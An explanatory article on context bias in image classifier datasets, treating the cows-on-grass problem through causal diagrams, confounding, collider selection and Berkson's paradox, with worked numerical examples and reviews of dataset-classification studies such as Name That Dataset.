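# Context Bias in Image Datasets as Confounding and Selection: How Models Learn Photographers' Habits and How Well Causal Methods Remove Them

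## Context features and the causal terms needed to discuss them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category. Suppose engineers train one to tell cows from camels, using web photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. They then give it a photograph of a clearly visible cow on a beach, and it returns "camel". The colour of the ground matched the animal so reliably in the training photographs that the program could classify nearly all of them by that colour alone. This is context bias, and it begins before training, with what people choose to photograph and share.

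The cow-on-the-beach example comes from two papers that later work has conflated. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows beside the tags that a commercial recognition service gave them. "Cow" was among the top five tags for a pasture scene but not for either of two beach scenes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) drew on this illustration for a thought experiment, which added camels. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training a neural network on cows and camels.

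### Labels, context and the held-out test

The label is the category a model has to predict, such as cow or camel. A context feature is anything in the image other than the labelled object that helps predict the label. It can be the ground, a fence, a rider, the camera angle or the size of the animal in the frame.

A context feature is spurious when its link to the label comes from how the data arose and may not hold where people use the model. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that someone who wanted to classify images by habitat would treat the background as the evidence and the animal as the distraction.

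Researchers disagree somewhat over the formal definition of a spurious attribute. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require it to be "non-predictive" of the label. Read literally, this is odd, because a model would not learn to rely on a feature that predicted nothing in the training set. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and they seem to be right, since a collection in which every cow stands on grass is worse than one with a few exceptions.

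Ordinary training means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training set. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With $n$ training images $x_i$, their labels $y_i$, the model's adjustable numbers $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong each prediction is, training looks for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

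The formula does not distinguish the object from its context. Horns and grass are both pixels in $x_i$, and training favors a model that uses the grass if doing so lowers the average loss.

Researchers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of the collection, training on the rest, and measuring accuracy on the held-out images. This doesn't detect reliance on context, because a random split gives both parts the same photographers, the same places and the same proportion of cows on grass. A model that relies on the ground therefore does well on both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. A program could sort them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position (stars and moons tend to sit in different places). If the test images share these regularities, all three rules give high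 accuracy, so the score can't show which one the program follows.

Shuffling data from different sources makes spurious patterns harder to identify. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the creators of the popular MNIST version mixed them so that the training and test sets would have similar writers. Arjovsky and colleagues write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and they argue that it discards the information needed to tell a stable pattern from a spurious one.

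The held-out test still gives a fair estimate of accuracy on new photographs from the same source. If the model will be used only on such photographs, relying on the ground does little harm. The estimate fails when the model is used where the mix of photographs is different.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A simple remedy is to measure a model's performance separately for each group of images instead of averaging over all of them. A group is all the images that share the same combination of label and context feature. A collection of cow and camel photographs taken on grass or sand has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Images are matching if the context is the usual one for the label, as with cows on grass and camels on sand, and mismatched otherwise.

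If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test set and the model gets a fraction $a_g$ of it right, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g.$$

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure on a group that makes up a small share of the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing cut-out birds on photographs of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. On a test set with the same proportions, a model that failed on every waterbird on land but made no other mistakes would have an average accuracy of 98.8 percent and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

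*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains worst-group accuracy as a guide to how a method would perform if the test data leaned heavily towards the hardest group. This reading is useful, but the measure has weaknesses. Someone must first identify the context feature and record it for every test image. Accuracy is undefined for a group with no images and unstable for a small one. With 56 test images, one more mistake lowers it by 1.8 percentage points. The images within a group can also change, for instance if the species of waterbirds on land change, which is the case the 2025 paper addresses.

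A poor worst-group score also leaves the cause open. We still need to know where the co-occurrence of object and context comes from, how a model learns it in training, how to detect that a given model has learned it, and what removes the effect. Where a co-occurrence comes from and whether it would survive some change are causal questions, which accuracy figures alone do not settle.

### Causal diagrams, confounders and backdoor paths

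A causal diagram is a drawing with variables as points and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, use a well-worn case: violent crime rises when ice cream sales rise. Ice cream does not make people violent. Hot weather raises both, and the diagram is

ice cream sales ← hot weather → violent crime

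Hot weather is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. It makes them go together even if neither affects the other.

The rest of this section uses terms from *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017). A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If they all point from X towards Y, the path carries an effect of X on Y. A backdoor path from X to Y starts with an arrow into X, as the path from ice cream sales to crime does. It can produce an association between X and Y that is not due to any effect of X.

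The diagram is an assumption. Whoever draws it assumes that there is no direct effect where an arrow is left out and no common cause beyond those shown. Pearl and colleagues state bluntly that no one can get a causal effect out of a dataset without a causal story. A wrong diagram gives wrong answers, possibly with no visible sign of error.

### Seeing and setting

"The crime rate when ice cream sales are high" can mean either the crime rate on days when sales happened to be high, written $P(Y \mid X = x)$, or the crime rate if somebody made sales high, written $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) makes the same distinction between a variable that happened to take a value and one that we set.

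For example, suppose a town has 100 hot days and 100 cool days. Sales are high on 80 of the hot days and 20 of the cool days. Violent crime occurs on half of the hot days and a fifth of the cool days, regardless of sales. Someone who only looks at the records sees violent crime on 44 of the 100 high-sales days (40 hot, 4 cool) and 26 of the 100 low-sales days.

If the town hands out free ice cream every day, sales no longer depend on the weather. This removes the arrow from hot weather to sales in the diagram, and so removes the backdoor path. Crime then occurs on 70 of the 200 days, or 35 percent. If the town instead shuts every ice cream shop, crime still occurs on 35 percent of days. Changing sales therefore has no effect on crime, even though observing sales helps predict it. Under the right conditions, one can calculate the 35 percent from the records alone by averaging over the weather,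 which is called backdoor adjustment.

The same notation applies to the cow on the beach. Among the training photographs, $P(\text{cow} \mid \text{ground} = \text{sand})$ is close to zero. But the ground has no effect on the correct label. If an editor pasted sand under every animal in the collection, each cow would still be a cow, so $P(\text{cow} \mid do(\text{ground} = \text{sand}))$ is the overall share of cows.

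Editing the background can, however, have a large effect on the *model's output*. A classifier that relies on the ground will switch from "cow" to "camel" when the editor changes the pixels under the animal. The effect on the animal and the effect on the model's output are separate causal questions, which the literature does not always distinguish.

### Colliders, selection and Berkson's paradox

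Two variables that don't affect each other can still be associated, either because they share a common cause or because the cases were selected by the value of a collider. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, so arrows meet at it in a causal graph. A path through a collider normally carries no association, but it starts to carry one when an analysis includes only cases with a single value of the collider.

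Greenland and Pearl give a minimal example in which we toss two independent coins and count the heads. The count depends on both coins. If we keep only the tosses with exactly one head, the coins always show opposite faces. Selecting tosses by their count creates this association, since neither coin influences the other.

Selection occurs when a dataset includes only some cases. When inclusion depends on two variables, it is a collider, and every case in the dataset has the same value for it, "included". *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces a range of biases in medical studies to this structure, in which researchers condition on a common effect of two variables or of their causes.

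The classic case of selection bias is Berkson's paradox. Joseph Berkson showed in 1946 that two diseases can be positively correlated among hospital patients even when they are independent in the population the patients come from (*A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, 2020). *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) states the general rule that observing a common consequence of two independent causes makes the causes dependent.

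In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, a tenth have disease A and, independently, a tenth have disease B. The hospital admits everyone with both diseases, one in ten of those with only one, and one in twenty of those with neither, who come in for other reasons, such as broken legs.

| | In the town | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 100 |
| Only A | 900 | 90 |
| Only B | 900 | 90 |
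| Neither | 8,100 | 405 |

In the town, 10 percent of people have B, whether or not they have A. In the hospital, 53 percent of patients with A also have B, compared with 18 percent of patients without A. A doctor who saw only hospital patients might well conclude that one disease causes the other.

The direction depends on the admission rule. If the hospital takes half of the people with one disease instead of a tenth, the two percentages swap places, and A seems to protect against B. In general, selection multiplies the odds ratio between the diseases (the odds of B among people with A, divided by the odds of B among people without A) by

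$$\frac{s_{\text{both}} \times s_{\text{neither}}}{s_{\text{only A}} \times s_{\text{only B}}},$$

where each $s$ is the chance of admission. Here the factor is 5 under the first rule and one fifth under the second.

Much the same scheme applies to photographs, with the animal and the ground as the two causes and inclusion in the dataset as the collider. If cows on grass and camels on sand are more likely to be included than mismatched scenes, animal and ground will be more strongly associated in the dataset than in the world, and could be associated in the dataset even if they were unrelated in the world. Anyone who works with the dataset is in the doctor's position because, as Greenland and Pearl observe, we can examine associations only among the selected cases.

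Steinmann and colleagues similarly divide spurious correlations into world-induced ones, which already hold outside the dataset, and sampling-induced ones, which data collection introduces. Their world-induced example is that waterbirds spend more time on water. This example also has a confounder in the strict sense, because a bird's physical traits influence both where it lives and whether people count it as a waterbird. They add that dealing with confounders may not remove every shortcut, since a model can also exploit a feature further down the same causal chain as the thing it should predict.

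In the causal sense, "confounder" means only a common cause, but many machine learning papers use it for any misleading feature, such as the grass in a photo of a cow. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this broader use. "Selection bias" is also ambiguous. Greenland and Pearl note that some writers, especially in econometrics, use it to mean confounding. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the green pastures to "a selection bias" without saying whether they mean that cows live on grass or that people prefer to photograph them there.

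Sorting the data has opposite effects in the two cases. Comparing hot days only with other hot days removes the false link between ice cream and crime, but comparing hospital patients only with each other created the false link between the diseases. Sorting the patients further generally won't remove the second link. The doctor needs data on people outside the hospital, or at least a good estimate of how likely each kind of person was to be admitted.

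## How photographers, uploaders and search engines shape a dataset

A photograph of a cow reaches a training set through a series of choices by mostly unconnected people and programs. Someone has to be near the cow, decide to photograph it, frame the shot, upload the picture and write a few words to go with it. A search query then has to match those words, an automatic filter has to let the photograph through, and for some datasets a worker has to confirm the label. These choices can link cows with grass in the dataset without anyone intending it.

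Small preferences compound across stages, because a scene's chance of inclusion is the product of its chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. Selection therefore multiplies the odds ratio between animal and ground by a separate factor at each stage. Suppose matching scenes are 1.2 times as likely as mismatched ones to pass each stage. Each stage then multiplies the odds ratio by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and six stages multiply it by about nine. In practice, though, some stages probably favour mismatched scenes.

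*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) distinguishes four kinds of bias in image datasets. Selection bias, in the paper's rather narrow sense, is the overrepresentation of particular kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of keyword searches. Capture bias comes from photographers shooting an object in similar ways. Label bias arises when categories are vague and annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias concerns the images without the object, which a model uses to learn to tell the object from everything else.

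### Being there and taking the picture

YFCC, a collection of 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, gives some idea of what people photograph when curators hardly intervene. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, found that it contains many outdoor scenes and people doing things together, which they attributed to Flickr users' preference for uploading personal photographs, landscapes and social occasions. A camel carrying tourists over a dune fits that description better than one eating scrub behind a herder's house, so YFCC probably overrepresents camels on sand.

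Geography also shapes a dataset. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list an imbalance of locations among the biases of image datasets and note that people who volunteer photographs may differ from everyone else in where they live and in their social and economic position. A collection drawn mainly from countries with green dairy farms would miss many cows that live on dusty streets and dry ground.

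Novelty has the opposite effect. A walker who passes a hundred cows in fields without stopping may well photograph one on a beach. This could increase the share of mismatched scenes at this stage, but it is hard to say by how much.

Framing determines how much context a picture contains. Psychologists have long known that people agree on a best, or canonical, view of many objects. For a horse, people prefer a side view from slightly off the axis and rank the view from above last. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections* (2012), Mezuman and Weiss checked whether web photographs follow the same preference. They searched Google Images for the twelve objects in the original laboratory experiment and manually sorted the top results by viewpoint. For eleven of the objects, the most frequent view was the one that laboratory subjects had preferred, or its mirror image.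 The exception was the horse, whose most frequent view had the second-best ratings.

They then applied a partly automatic method to hundreds of categories, mostly mammals. The favourite was a side or frontal view for more than 60 percent of the categories. How often we see a view in life does not fully explain these preferences. People usually look down at dogs, but many of the favoured photographs were taken from the dog's own height. Close-ups of the face were common for cats and apes but much less common for large animals such as horses. If cows are photographed like horses, the typical cow photograph shows the whole animal from the side, with the ground it stands on.

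One weakness of this evidence is that search engines supplied all the images. Mezuman and Weiss attribute the pattern to people choosing pictures for their web pages, and they found similar preferences in Yahoo's results and in ImageNet, a large labelled dataset. But ImageNet's makers also began with search engines, so the ranking programs may have contributed to the pattern. Torralba and Efros noticed that nearly every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right, and ranking may have contributed to that too.

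Raw uploads are much messier. In *Finding Iconic Images* (2009), Berg and Berg collected up to 100,000 Flickr images for each of 17 category names. They were looking for iconic images, which show a large object clearly separate from its background. More than half of the images tagged with a category were not good representatives of it, because the object was missing or the depiction was poor or abstract. Much of the tidiness of object datasets must therefore come from later stages, which discard the small, half-hidden and off-centre objects that people do photograph.

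### Captions, queries and filters

An uploaded photograph is of little use to a dataset builder unless the words beside it mention the object. People who caption or tag images choose what to mention. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) call this human reporting bias and distinguish "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying". A photograph of a holiday cottage with three cows in the next field will probably have a caption about the cottage, so a search for cows will miss it. A cow on a beach is surprising enough that the caption may well mention both the cow and the beach. Captioning could therefore favour photographs of animals in unexpected places and remove those in which the animal is incidental.

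Tags also don't always match what an image shows. Berg and Berg found photos of house cats under "tiger", because people name their pets Tiger, and photos of sporting events under "cup".

The search queries used to collect a dataset determine which captioned images it includes. To train CLIP, a model that matches images with text, OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI kept up to 20,000 pairs per query to balance the collection. This limits how far popular subjects can outnumber rare ones, but it doesn't balance the contexts within a subject, so all 20,000 images for a cow query could show cows on grass.

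Goldman and Tsotsos compare the usual way of building datasets to quota sampling in opinion polls, where interviewers must find a fixed number of people from each group but can choose whom to approach. Quota samples give reliable estimates only under strong assumptions, including that selection within each group is close to random. The first few thousand search results for "cow" are far from a random sample of cows. They conclude that dataset bias is unsolvable. Their point about quotas holds, but this conclusion goes further than most users of a model need, since a sample can be unrepresentative in many ways that don't affect a given task.

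For the largest collections, an automatic filter does most of the discarding. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, and Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, published an open substitute of 400 million image-text pairs, which they had filtered with CLIP itself. CLIP turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and a text $t$ into a list $g(t)$. The filter computes their cosine similarity,

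$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert},$$

and drops the pair if $s$ is below a threshold. Accounts of the threshold differ slightly: *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives 0.3 and *T-MARS* (2023) gives 0.281. For LAION-5B, the larger successor, the builders had 50 billion pairs before this step, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports, and they released 5.85 billion. Roughly one pair in nine survived.

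Such a filter can pass on the biases of the model it uses. If CLIP has learned to associate cows with pasture, a beach photograph captioned "cow" will tend to score lower than a pasture photograph with the same caption, so more beach photographs will fall below the threshold. A caption that also mentions the beach might raise the score enough to keep the photograph. Zeng and colleagues warn in general terms that filters can pass on bias, and they suspect this happened in DataComp, a collection of about a billion web images whose makers favoured images resembling those in ImageNet. DataComp has fewer distinct objects per image than the two other collections they studied, possibly because ImageNet pictures tend to show one main object.

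According to *T-MARS*, the makers of LAION-400M also removed pairs with non-English captions. This filter would have excluded a herder's photograph of a camel with an Arabic caption, however clear the picture.

Labelling, if it happens, is the last stage. ImageNet's workers had to verify that each image contained the object, with no instruction about viewpoint, so their check did not restore what earlier stages had removed. Curators also choose which images *without* the object to include. Torralba and Efros ask how a classifier could learn to recognise a boat rather than the water around it if the dataset has no empty rivers, lakes and seas. To measure the effect, they trained car detectors on six datasets and tested each one on cars from its own dataset mixed with car-free images from all six. Performance fell by 16 to 20 percent for three popular datasets but did not fall for ImageNet,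 whose negative images are more varied. Photographs of empty meadows would similarly help a classifier distinguish cows from their surroundings, but few people upload photographs to show that an object is absent.

### Name That Dataset

If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, nobody could tell which one an image came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with a task called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets to name an image's source. It was right on 39 percent of new images, compared with 8 percent for guessing.

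Some of the twelve datasets had different aims, so the two researchers repeated the test on cut-out cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and PASCAL showed cars from unusual angles.

These differences made car classifiers perform worse on datasets they had not been trained on. Their average precision, which measures how well a program ranks images with cars above images without them, had a mean of 53.4 percent on the dataset that supplied the training images and 27.5 percent on the others. Torralba and Efros also estimated that one LabelMe photograph of a car was as useful as 0.26 of a PASCAL photograph in training a detector for the PASCAL test.

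Later datasets are thousands of times larger, and their builders hoped they were less biased. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with a modern neural network and a million training images from each of YFCC, DataComp and CC, a set of 12 million captioned web images. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine learning backgrounds averaged 45.4 percent on the same task, although they could browse the labelled training images without a time limit.

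As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise small training sets of this kind, but on new images it did no better than chance. So the 84.7 percent accuracy must come from real differences between the collections.

They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of six. Accuracy exceeded 80 percent in 16 of them and fell between 62.8 and 72.1 percent in the other four, which are the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION. The images were harder to tell apart where the collection procedures were alike, as the builders of both datasets drew on the web archive Common Crawl and filtered it with CLIP.

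### Content or file size?

Liu and He acknowledged that it was unclear what the network had learned. Zeng and colleagues investigated by removing most of the information from each image and training a new classifier on what was left. Zeng and colleagues' baseline accuracy was 82.0 percent, a little below Liu and He's figure because they trained for less time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
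|---|---|
| Original photograph | 82.0 |
| Fine detail and sharp edges only | 79.2 |
| Object outlines, without names | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1 |
| Object category of each pixel | 69.8 |
| Long machine-written caption | 66.1 |
| One-sentence machine-written caption | 63.8 |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9 |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour only | 48.5 |
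| Guessing | 33.3 |

The figures don't add up to a whole, because the same difference can appear in several rows. For example, a product photograph on a white background has a bright average colour, a simple outline and a short caption. The captions are important evidence because a program that reads only "a group of people standing on a beach" can often tell Flickr from the wider web without seeing the image.

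Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that content contributes much less to the high scores than this suggests. Images in the three collections have different typical sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels before training leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. To test whether networks used those traces, the two researchers gave meaningless generated textures to three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. Of 1,000 textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a size common in CC, they assigned about half to CC.

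This shows that the networks use resolution, but not that they use little else, because a meaningless texture contains no other clues. In a second experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels, which blurs the traces of resolution, and then enlarged it again. Accuracy dropped from about 85 percent to about 70, still twice the rate for guessing. They also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a shrunken and re-enlarged copy, and accuracy rose to 88 or 89 percent. They attributed this result to traces of resizing, but the difference images also keep the outlines of objects, and Zeng and colleagues got 73 percent accuracy from outlines.

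Their alternative avoids training on dataset names. They pass the images through DINOv2, a network that learned without labels to give similar codes to similar images, sort the codes into three clusters, and count how often cluster and dataset agree. For YFCC, CC and DataComp, they agree 46.95 percent of the time, not far above chance. The method ignores resolution. When given DataComp images and sharpened copies of them, it scored 50.01 percent, where chance is 50. A version of DINOv2 trained to tell the two apart scored 95.36 percent.

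Clustering probably misses some differences that matter for context bias, though, because it divides images along whatever differences are largest. Imagine two sets of cow photographs that differ only in how often the cow stands on sand. If the largest division in both is between close-ups and distant views, the clusters will follow that division and the score will be at chance, even though a model would learn different things about sand from each set. The true contribution of content seems to lie between the 47 percent from clustering and the mid-60s from captions.

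Both sides agree on what the datasets contain. Saleknia and Sabokrou looked at the images their method clustered correctly and saw people and interiors in CC, product photographs in DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles in YFCC. Zeng and colleagues describe YFCC and DataComp in much the same way.

### What the test can show about selection

For two collections A and B of equal size, the best possible accuracy at naming the source is

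$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_x \lvert P_A(x) - P_B(x)\rvert,$$

where $P_A(x)$ is the share of A's images that look like $x$. Suppose all the images show cows, and we record only the ground. If 95 percent of A's cows and 60 percent of B's stand on grass, the sum is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and the best accuracy is 67.5 percent. An accuracy above chance proves that at least one collection is not a random sample of the world's cows. It doesn't tell us which one, or at what stage the difference arose.

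If 95 percent of the cows in both collections stand on grass, compared with 70 percent in the world, the best accuracy at telling the collections apart is 50 percent, so the test doesn't reveal the bias they share. Torralba and Efros thought capture bias might be similar across datasets, and they pointed out that measuring a dataset against the real visual world would require another dataset, which could be biased too. Dataset classification is therefore least able to detect the habits that nearly all photographers share, and when a model is trained on one web collection and tested on another, the same habits will be present in both.

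The test also doesn't use labels. YFCC could have more grass than DataComp under cows and camels alike, with no link between animal and ground in either dataset. To find such a link, we have to test whether context predicts the label within a single dataset.

### Who stands in front of what

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict whether annotators had described a person in a photograph as male or female, then hid parts of the image to see what the prediction depended on. They stress that they don't endorse gender recognition and used it only to study the data. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen "female" image a higher female score than a randomly chosen "male" one, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

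On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, the AUC for distinguishing men from women was 93.4 percent with whole images and 70.8 percent with a rectangle covering the person completely. Some of the remaining signal came from the rectangle. Its size and position alone gave 58.0 percent, because women took up more of the frame on average (18 percent of the image, against 13 for men). A list of the other objects present, without the image, gave 75.4 percent. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were associated with men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears with women.

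A model that predicted gender from only an image's average red, green and blue values scored 58.0 percent. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Grass is thus a context feature for men in COCO, much as it is for cows in animal photos.

The pattern also carried over between datasets. A network trained on COCO images with the person covered reached 60.7 percent on OpenImages, compared with 63.3 percent for a network trained on OpenImages itself. Name That Dataset would miss this kind of shared skew.

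Meister and colleagues make no causal claims about these correlations, which could have arisen at several stages. More men than women may play field sports. Photographers may prefer to shoot men in action and women standing still, which matches the poses that the networks associated with each. Captions may also contribute, since COCO's gender labels come from what caption writers chose to mention. A writer who sees a distant figure on a pitch might write "man" even if a closer look would have left the person's gender unclear.

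## Confounding or selection: two causes of the same co-occurrence

A collection of 1,000 photographs contains 500 cows and 500 camels, and 95 percent of the animals stand on their usual ground:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 | 25 |
| Camel | 25 | 475 |

Cows outnumber camels 19 to 1 on grass, and camels outnumber cows 19 to 1 on sand, so the odds ratio between animal and ground is 19 × 19 = 361. Selection could have produced this association even if neither animal favours either ground, and so could confounding, even if no photographer prefers one scene to another.

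### Selection from a balanced world

Suppose people see cows and camels 10,000 times, 2,500 times in each combination of animal and ground. Animal and ground are then independent among sightings, with an odds ratio of 1. A matching scene has a 19 percent chance of passing every stage from the photographer to the final filter, and a mismatched scene has a 1 percent chance.

| Scene | Sightings | Chance of inclusion | Photographs |
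|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 2,500 | 0.19 | 475 |
| Cow on sand | 2,500 | 0.01 | 25 |
| Camel on grass | 2,500 | 0.01 | 25 |
| Camel on sand | 2,500 | 0.19 | 475 |

The formula for the hospital patients applies here too. Selection multiplies the odds ratio by

$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.19}{0.01 \times 0.01} = 19^2 = 361,$$

so it accounts for the whole association. A 19-fold preference would be extreme for any single decision. Spread evenly over six stages, though, it only requires each stage to pass matching scenes 1.63 times as often as mismatched ones.

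The causal diagram is

animal → included in the dataset ← ground

Inclusion is a collider, but selecting on a collider does not always distort the odds ratio between its causes. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the odds ratio is unchanged if the factor by which each cause multiplies the chance of inclusion does not depend on the other cause. This holds however strong the two effects are.

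For instance, suppose photographs of camels are twice as likely to enter the dataset as photographs of cows, and grass scenes are three times as likely as sand scenes. The inclusion rates could be 2 percent for cows on sand, 6 percent for cows on grass, 4 percent for camels on sand and 12 percent for camels on grass. The balanced world then yields 50, 150, 100 and 300 photographs, respectively. Cows make up a third of the animals on both sand and grass, so the odds ratio is still 1. Selection creates context bias when people favour particular *pairings* of animal and background, beyond any general preference for one animal or one background.

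### Two regions and no selection

In the second history, every sighting has the same chance of inclusion, but the sightings come from two equally common regions. In region A, an animal is a cow with probability $p$ and the ground is grass with probability $p$, independently. In region B, both probabilities are $1-p$. To match the table, cows on grass must make up 47.5 percent of all the photographs:

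$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = 0.475, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.9}}{2} \approx 0.974.$$

With 500 photographs from each region, the expected numbers are:

| Scene | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 474.7 | 0.3 | 475 |
| Cow on sand | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Camel on grass | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Camel on sand | 0.3 | 474.7 | 475 |

The region is a confounder:

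animal ← region → ground

Farmers in a rainy region keep cows, and rain also makes grass grow. Within region A, cows make up 97.4 percent of the animals on grass and 97.4 percent of those on sand, so sorting the photographs by region removes the association. Sorting by region doesn't help in the first history. If the 10,000 balanced sightings came from two regions with the same mix of scenes and the same inclusion rates, the odds ratio would be 361 in each.

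An analyst cannot tell from the four counts alone whether confounding or selection produced them. Collecting more photographs in the same way would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The analyst needs information from outside the table, either a record of where each photograph was taken or data on sightings that were never photographed.

A model that looks only at the ground is right on 95 percent of the dataset under both histories, but its accuracy outside the dataset differs. In the balanced world, it is right on only 50 percent of all sightings. In the world with two regions, it stays at 95 percent in each region, although always answering "cow" in region A would be right 97.4 percent of the time. But in a third region, where cows and sand each have probability 0.974, the model is right only 5 percent of the time.

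Confounding and selection can be hard to tell apart, even for a researcher who draws the causal diagram. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, draws the cow and camel problem as selection, with arrows from animal and ground into an inclusion variable. The example is a database of cows from French organic farms and camels from Middle Eastern deserts, which includes a photograph if it comes from either place. But this rule selects photographs by place, regardless of the animal or ground they show. Each place has its own usual animal and ground, so sorting the photographs by place would remove most of the association. This looks more like confounding by place than selection.

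Chaibub Neto's second database has cows from semi-arid African grasslands and camels from the Sahara. The grass in the grasslands is green in the rainy season and beige in the dry season, so under either diagram, colour and animal go together less closely than in the first database.

Real collections probably mix confounding and selection. An odds ratio of 361 in a dataset could be an odds ratio of 19 in the world multiplied by a selection factor of 19. Matching scenes would only have to be about 4.4 times as likely to be included as mismatched ones to produce that selection factor. Any other pair of factors with the same product would fit the data equally well.

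### What an analyst can recover from selected photographs

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, worked out when selection does no lasting damage. Let $X$ be the ground, $Y$ the animal and $S$ inclusion, with $S=1$ for cases in the dataset. We want $P(y \mid x)$, the share of cows among all animals on sand, say, but have only $P(x, y \mid S=1)$. They call $P(y \mid x)$ recoverable if the causal diagram and the selected data together determine it. Their first theorem is that this happens if and only if

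$$S \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid X,$$

meaning that once we know the ground, inclusion gives no further information about the animal. The analyst reads this off the diagram. There are three simple cases.

The condition holds if inclusion depends only on the ground. A photographer who avoids beaches takes fewer beach pictures, but the share of those pictures that show cows is still correct.

If inclusion depends only on the animal, the condition fails. Dataset builders often create this case by collecting a fixed number of images for each label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 animals are cows and the rest are camels, with 80 percent of the cows and 20 percent of the camels on grass and the others on sand. Cows make up 180 of the 260 animals on sand, or 69 percent. In a dataset with 500 of each animal and no other selection, they make up 100 of the 500 on sand, or 20 percent. The odds ratio between animal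 and ground is 16 in both cases. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) notes that the odds ratio does not depend on how common each animal or each ground is. The share of each animal on sand is also unchanged, so the 69 percent can be recovered if another source shows that 90 percent of the animals are cows. Equal quotas for each label therefore distort predictions but do not by themselves create a link between label and context.

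If inclusion depends on both, as in the balanced world, no method can recover $P(y \mid x)$ from the selected data without further assumptions, however many cases there are. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this using pairs of models that imply the same distribution for the selected data but different values of $P(y \mid x)$ in the population, much like the two histories above. They add that randomised experiments can't remove selection bias, and that analysts can rarely detect it from the data.

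Outside data can rescue the third case. Suppose there is some further variable $C$ such that, given $C$ and the ground, inclusion is independent of the animal. If the dataset records $C$, and we also know how $C$ is distributed on each kind of ground in the world, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c, S=1)\, P(c \mid x).$$

The first factor comes from the biased dataset, the second from outside it.

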